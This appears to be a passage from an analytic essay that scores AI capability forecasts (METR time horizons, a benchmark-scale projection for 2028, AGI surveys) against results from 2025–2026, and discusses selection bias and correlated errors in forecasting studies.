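METR's first report, in March 2025, extrapolated a doubling every seven months. As *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* summarises it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 50 minutes, and the trend suggested month-long tasks between 2027 and 2031. To compare this with November 2026, start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and add 21 months, which is three doublings:

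50 minutes × 2³ = 400 minutes, or 6.7 hours

Starting the seven-month trend from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 gives 12 hours instead. Faisal reported a working week for GPT-6 Astra and other models in November 2026. If that means 40 hours, the trend's forecasts were three to six times too low after less than two years.

METR's first report also included a faster trend, based on only six data points, in which the time horizon doubled about every four months. Extending that trend in the same way gives 32 hours from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 49 hours from o3, and the actual result fell between the two. Averaging the faster and slower growth rates would still have given a forecast that was too low, but by less than a factor of three from either starting point.

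The month-long forecast cannot be checked yet. A working month is about 170 hours, roughly two doublings from 40 hours. Models would reach 170 hours in mid-2027 if the doubling time is 3.6 months, and in early 2028 if it is seven months. Both dates are near the start of METR's range.

People who followed these data revised their views in both directions. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that very fast progress could have produced an eight-hour horizon by then. GPT-5's result suggested progress only somewhat faster than the historical rate. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. By early March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this already seemed too conservative,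 because METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The November figure is close to her 80th percentile, a reasonable result for a single forecast.

*METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute. There was no sign of a slowdown by November 2026, but the forecast extends through 2027.

All of these scores depend on an uncertain outcome. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, wider than the range Cotra had forecast. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* records that METR first reported 14.5 hours for this model and then corrected it to 12.0, and that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs first scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours. The March 2025 trend and the November 2026 outcome also come from different sets of tasks. Measurement error alone could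 explain a miss by a factor of 1.7, but not a threefold miss.

### An open projection for October 2028

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* made a longer forecast, which resolves in October 2028. The paper extended its trend of 0.55 units a year to a capability of about 4.4 at that date, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. If the trend holds, the best model in November 2026 should be at about 3.35.

Epoch AI now publishes scores on a different scale, so the comparison needs a conversion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are at 1.81 and 2.65 in the paper and at 130 and 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which makes one unit equal to about 24 index points. The record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 is then:

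2.65 + (174 − 150)/24 = 3.65

That is about 0.3 units above the projected path, or roughly half a year ahead. Using the later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the paper also lists, at 1.97, reduces the gap to about 0.1 units.

The lead is also recent. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives an earlier record of 166, which converts to about 3.3, almost exactly on the path. Part of the rise from 166 to 174 could come from Epoch's new fitting method.

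The paper's formula for converting capability into a time horizon offers a second check:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

At 3.35, the formula gives about 40 hours, the same as METR's working week. By this measure, progress is on the path, not ahead of it. At 3.65, it gives about 120 hours, three times what METR found, so the link between the two measures may be weakening for long tasks. At 4.4, it gives about 1,900 hours, nearly a year of full-time work. The paper's forecast for the 2028 time horizon is 17 weeks (95% interval 2.6 to 30), which fits the formula only if a week means 168 hours.

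Even if the projection proves accurate, it will have forecast only test results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried the two models at the top of the index on tasks from Epoch's own work, and neither met Epoch's standard for its employees.

### Which technologies stay in the record

Long cost records leave out most failed products, such as magnetic bubble memory. In the 1970s, several companies expected it to replace disk drives, but they had largely abandoned it by the late 1980s. A forecaster in the 1970s would have drawn a curve for it as readily as for disks.

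Suppose forecasters predict tenfold improvement for each of 20 new technologies. Twelve survive, and their forecasts are typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. The other eight stall after doubling their performance, so their forecasts are five times too high. If records exist only for the survivors, a later study will find a typical error of a factor of 1.5 and no very large misses, even though 40% of the forecasts failed badly.

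Lists like Kahn and Wiener's suffer less from this because they still include the predictions that failed. But someone still has to choose which list to score, and Kahn and Wiener's was famous. Studies of forecasting methods are subject to similar selection. Tsai and colleagues narrowed 5,498 search results to 25 relevant studies, and researchers have less reason to publish a new curve if it forecasts badly.

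Unlike bubble memory, AI benchmarks fall out of use because of success. Developers stop reporting results once models score near 100%. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 64% to above 90% in a year, and OpenAI had already stopped reporting it by then because of flawed tests and signs that models had seen the answers. A ten-year forecast for such a benchmark would be right only in the trivial sense that the score ended near its ceiling. Linked scales can last longer, but their maintainers change the units and the method over time, as the conversion for October 2028 shows.

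### How many separate tests there are

Seven of the nine AI forecasts above concern 2025 and 2026, so they aren't seven independent tests. Reasoning models and large-scale reinforcement learning raised scores on all of these measures in that period, so a forecaster who missed that one development would have underestimated several of them. The energy results have the same problem. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* quotes the research team's warning that the study covers one period and a group of correlated technologies.

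A standard formula shows how much this matters. If the errors of n forecasts are equally variable and each pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is as informative as this many independent errors:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Six technologies with a correlation of 0.5 provide only as much evidence as 1.7 independent ones. The finding that curves and experts both underestimated progress is therefore close to a single observation about energy in the 2010s. It doesn't justify correcting every chip price forecast for pessimism, especially since two of the largest hardware errors in the table above came from forecasts that were too optimistic.

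So few tests are also weak evidence about calibration. A method whose 90% ranges contain only 75% of outcomes would still get ten out of ten independent forecasts inside its ranges about 6% of the time, and eight or more about half the time. No single method has produced even ten independent long-range forecasts of AI that have resolved.

### What AGI forecasts lack

The shortage is worst for forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say the field lacks resolved forecasts for calibration, benchmarks that resist saturation and gaming, up-to-date knowledge of what AI models can do, and independent checks of influential models.

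Because the outcomes aren't known yet, the main evidence about reliability is how much the forecasts change. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines to outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, to 2047. The date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. The two questions describe similar levels of ability, yet the answers are 69 years apart, and changing a question's wording can shift its answer by 10 to 15 years. Sarma and colleagues are somewhat reassured that surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates. But these methods draw on the same news about AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, as with the energy forecasts.

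They recommend that forecasters be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. This is difficult when those organisations control access to the evidence. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Other forecasters can score their predictions against METR's conclusion, but they can't check whether that conclusion is right.

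Sarma and colleagues also suggest forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones that would resolve in a year or two. These would help with long-range forecasts only if the people or methods that do well over short periods also do well over long ones. In 2020, *Forecasting AI Progress* proposed testing whether short-range and long-range calibration are correlated. Kurzweil's pair of hardware forecasts gives a small reason for caution, because his curve would have looked accurate in 2009 but missed by a factor of at least 40 ten years later.
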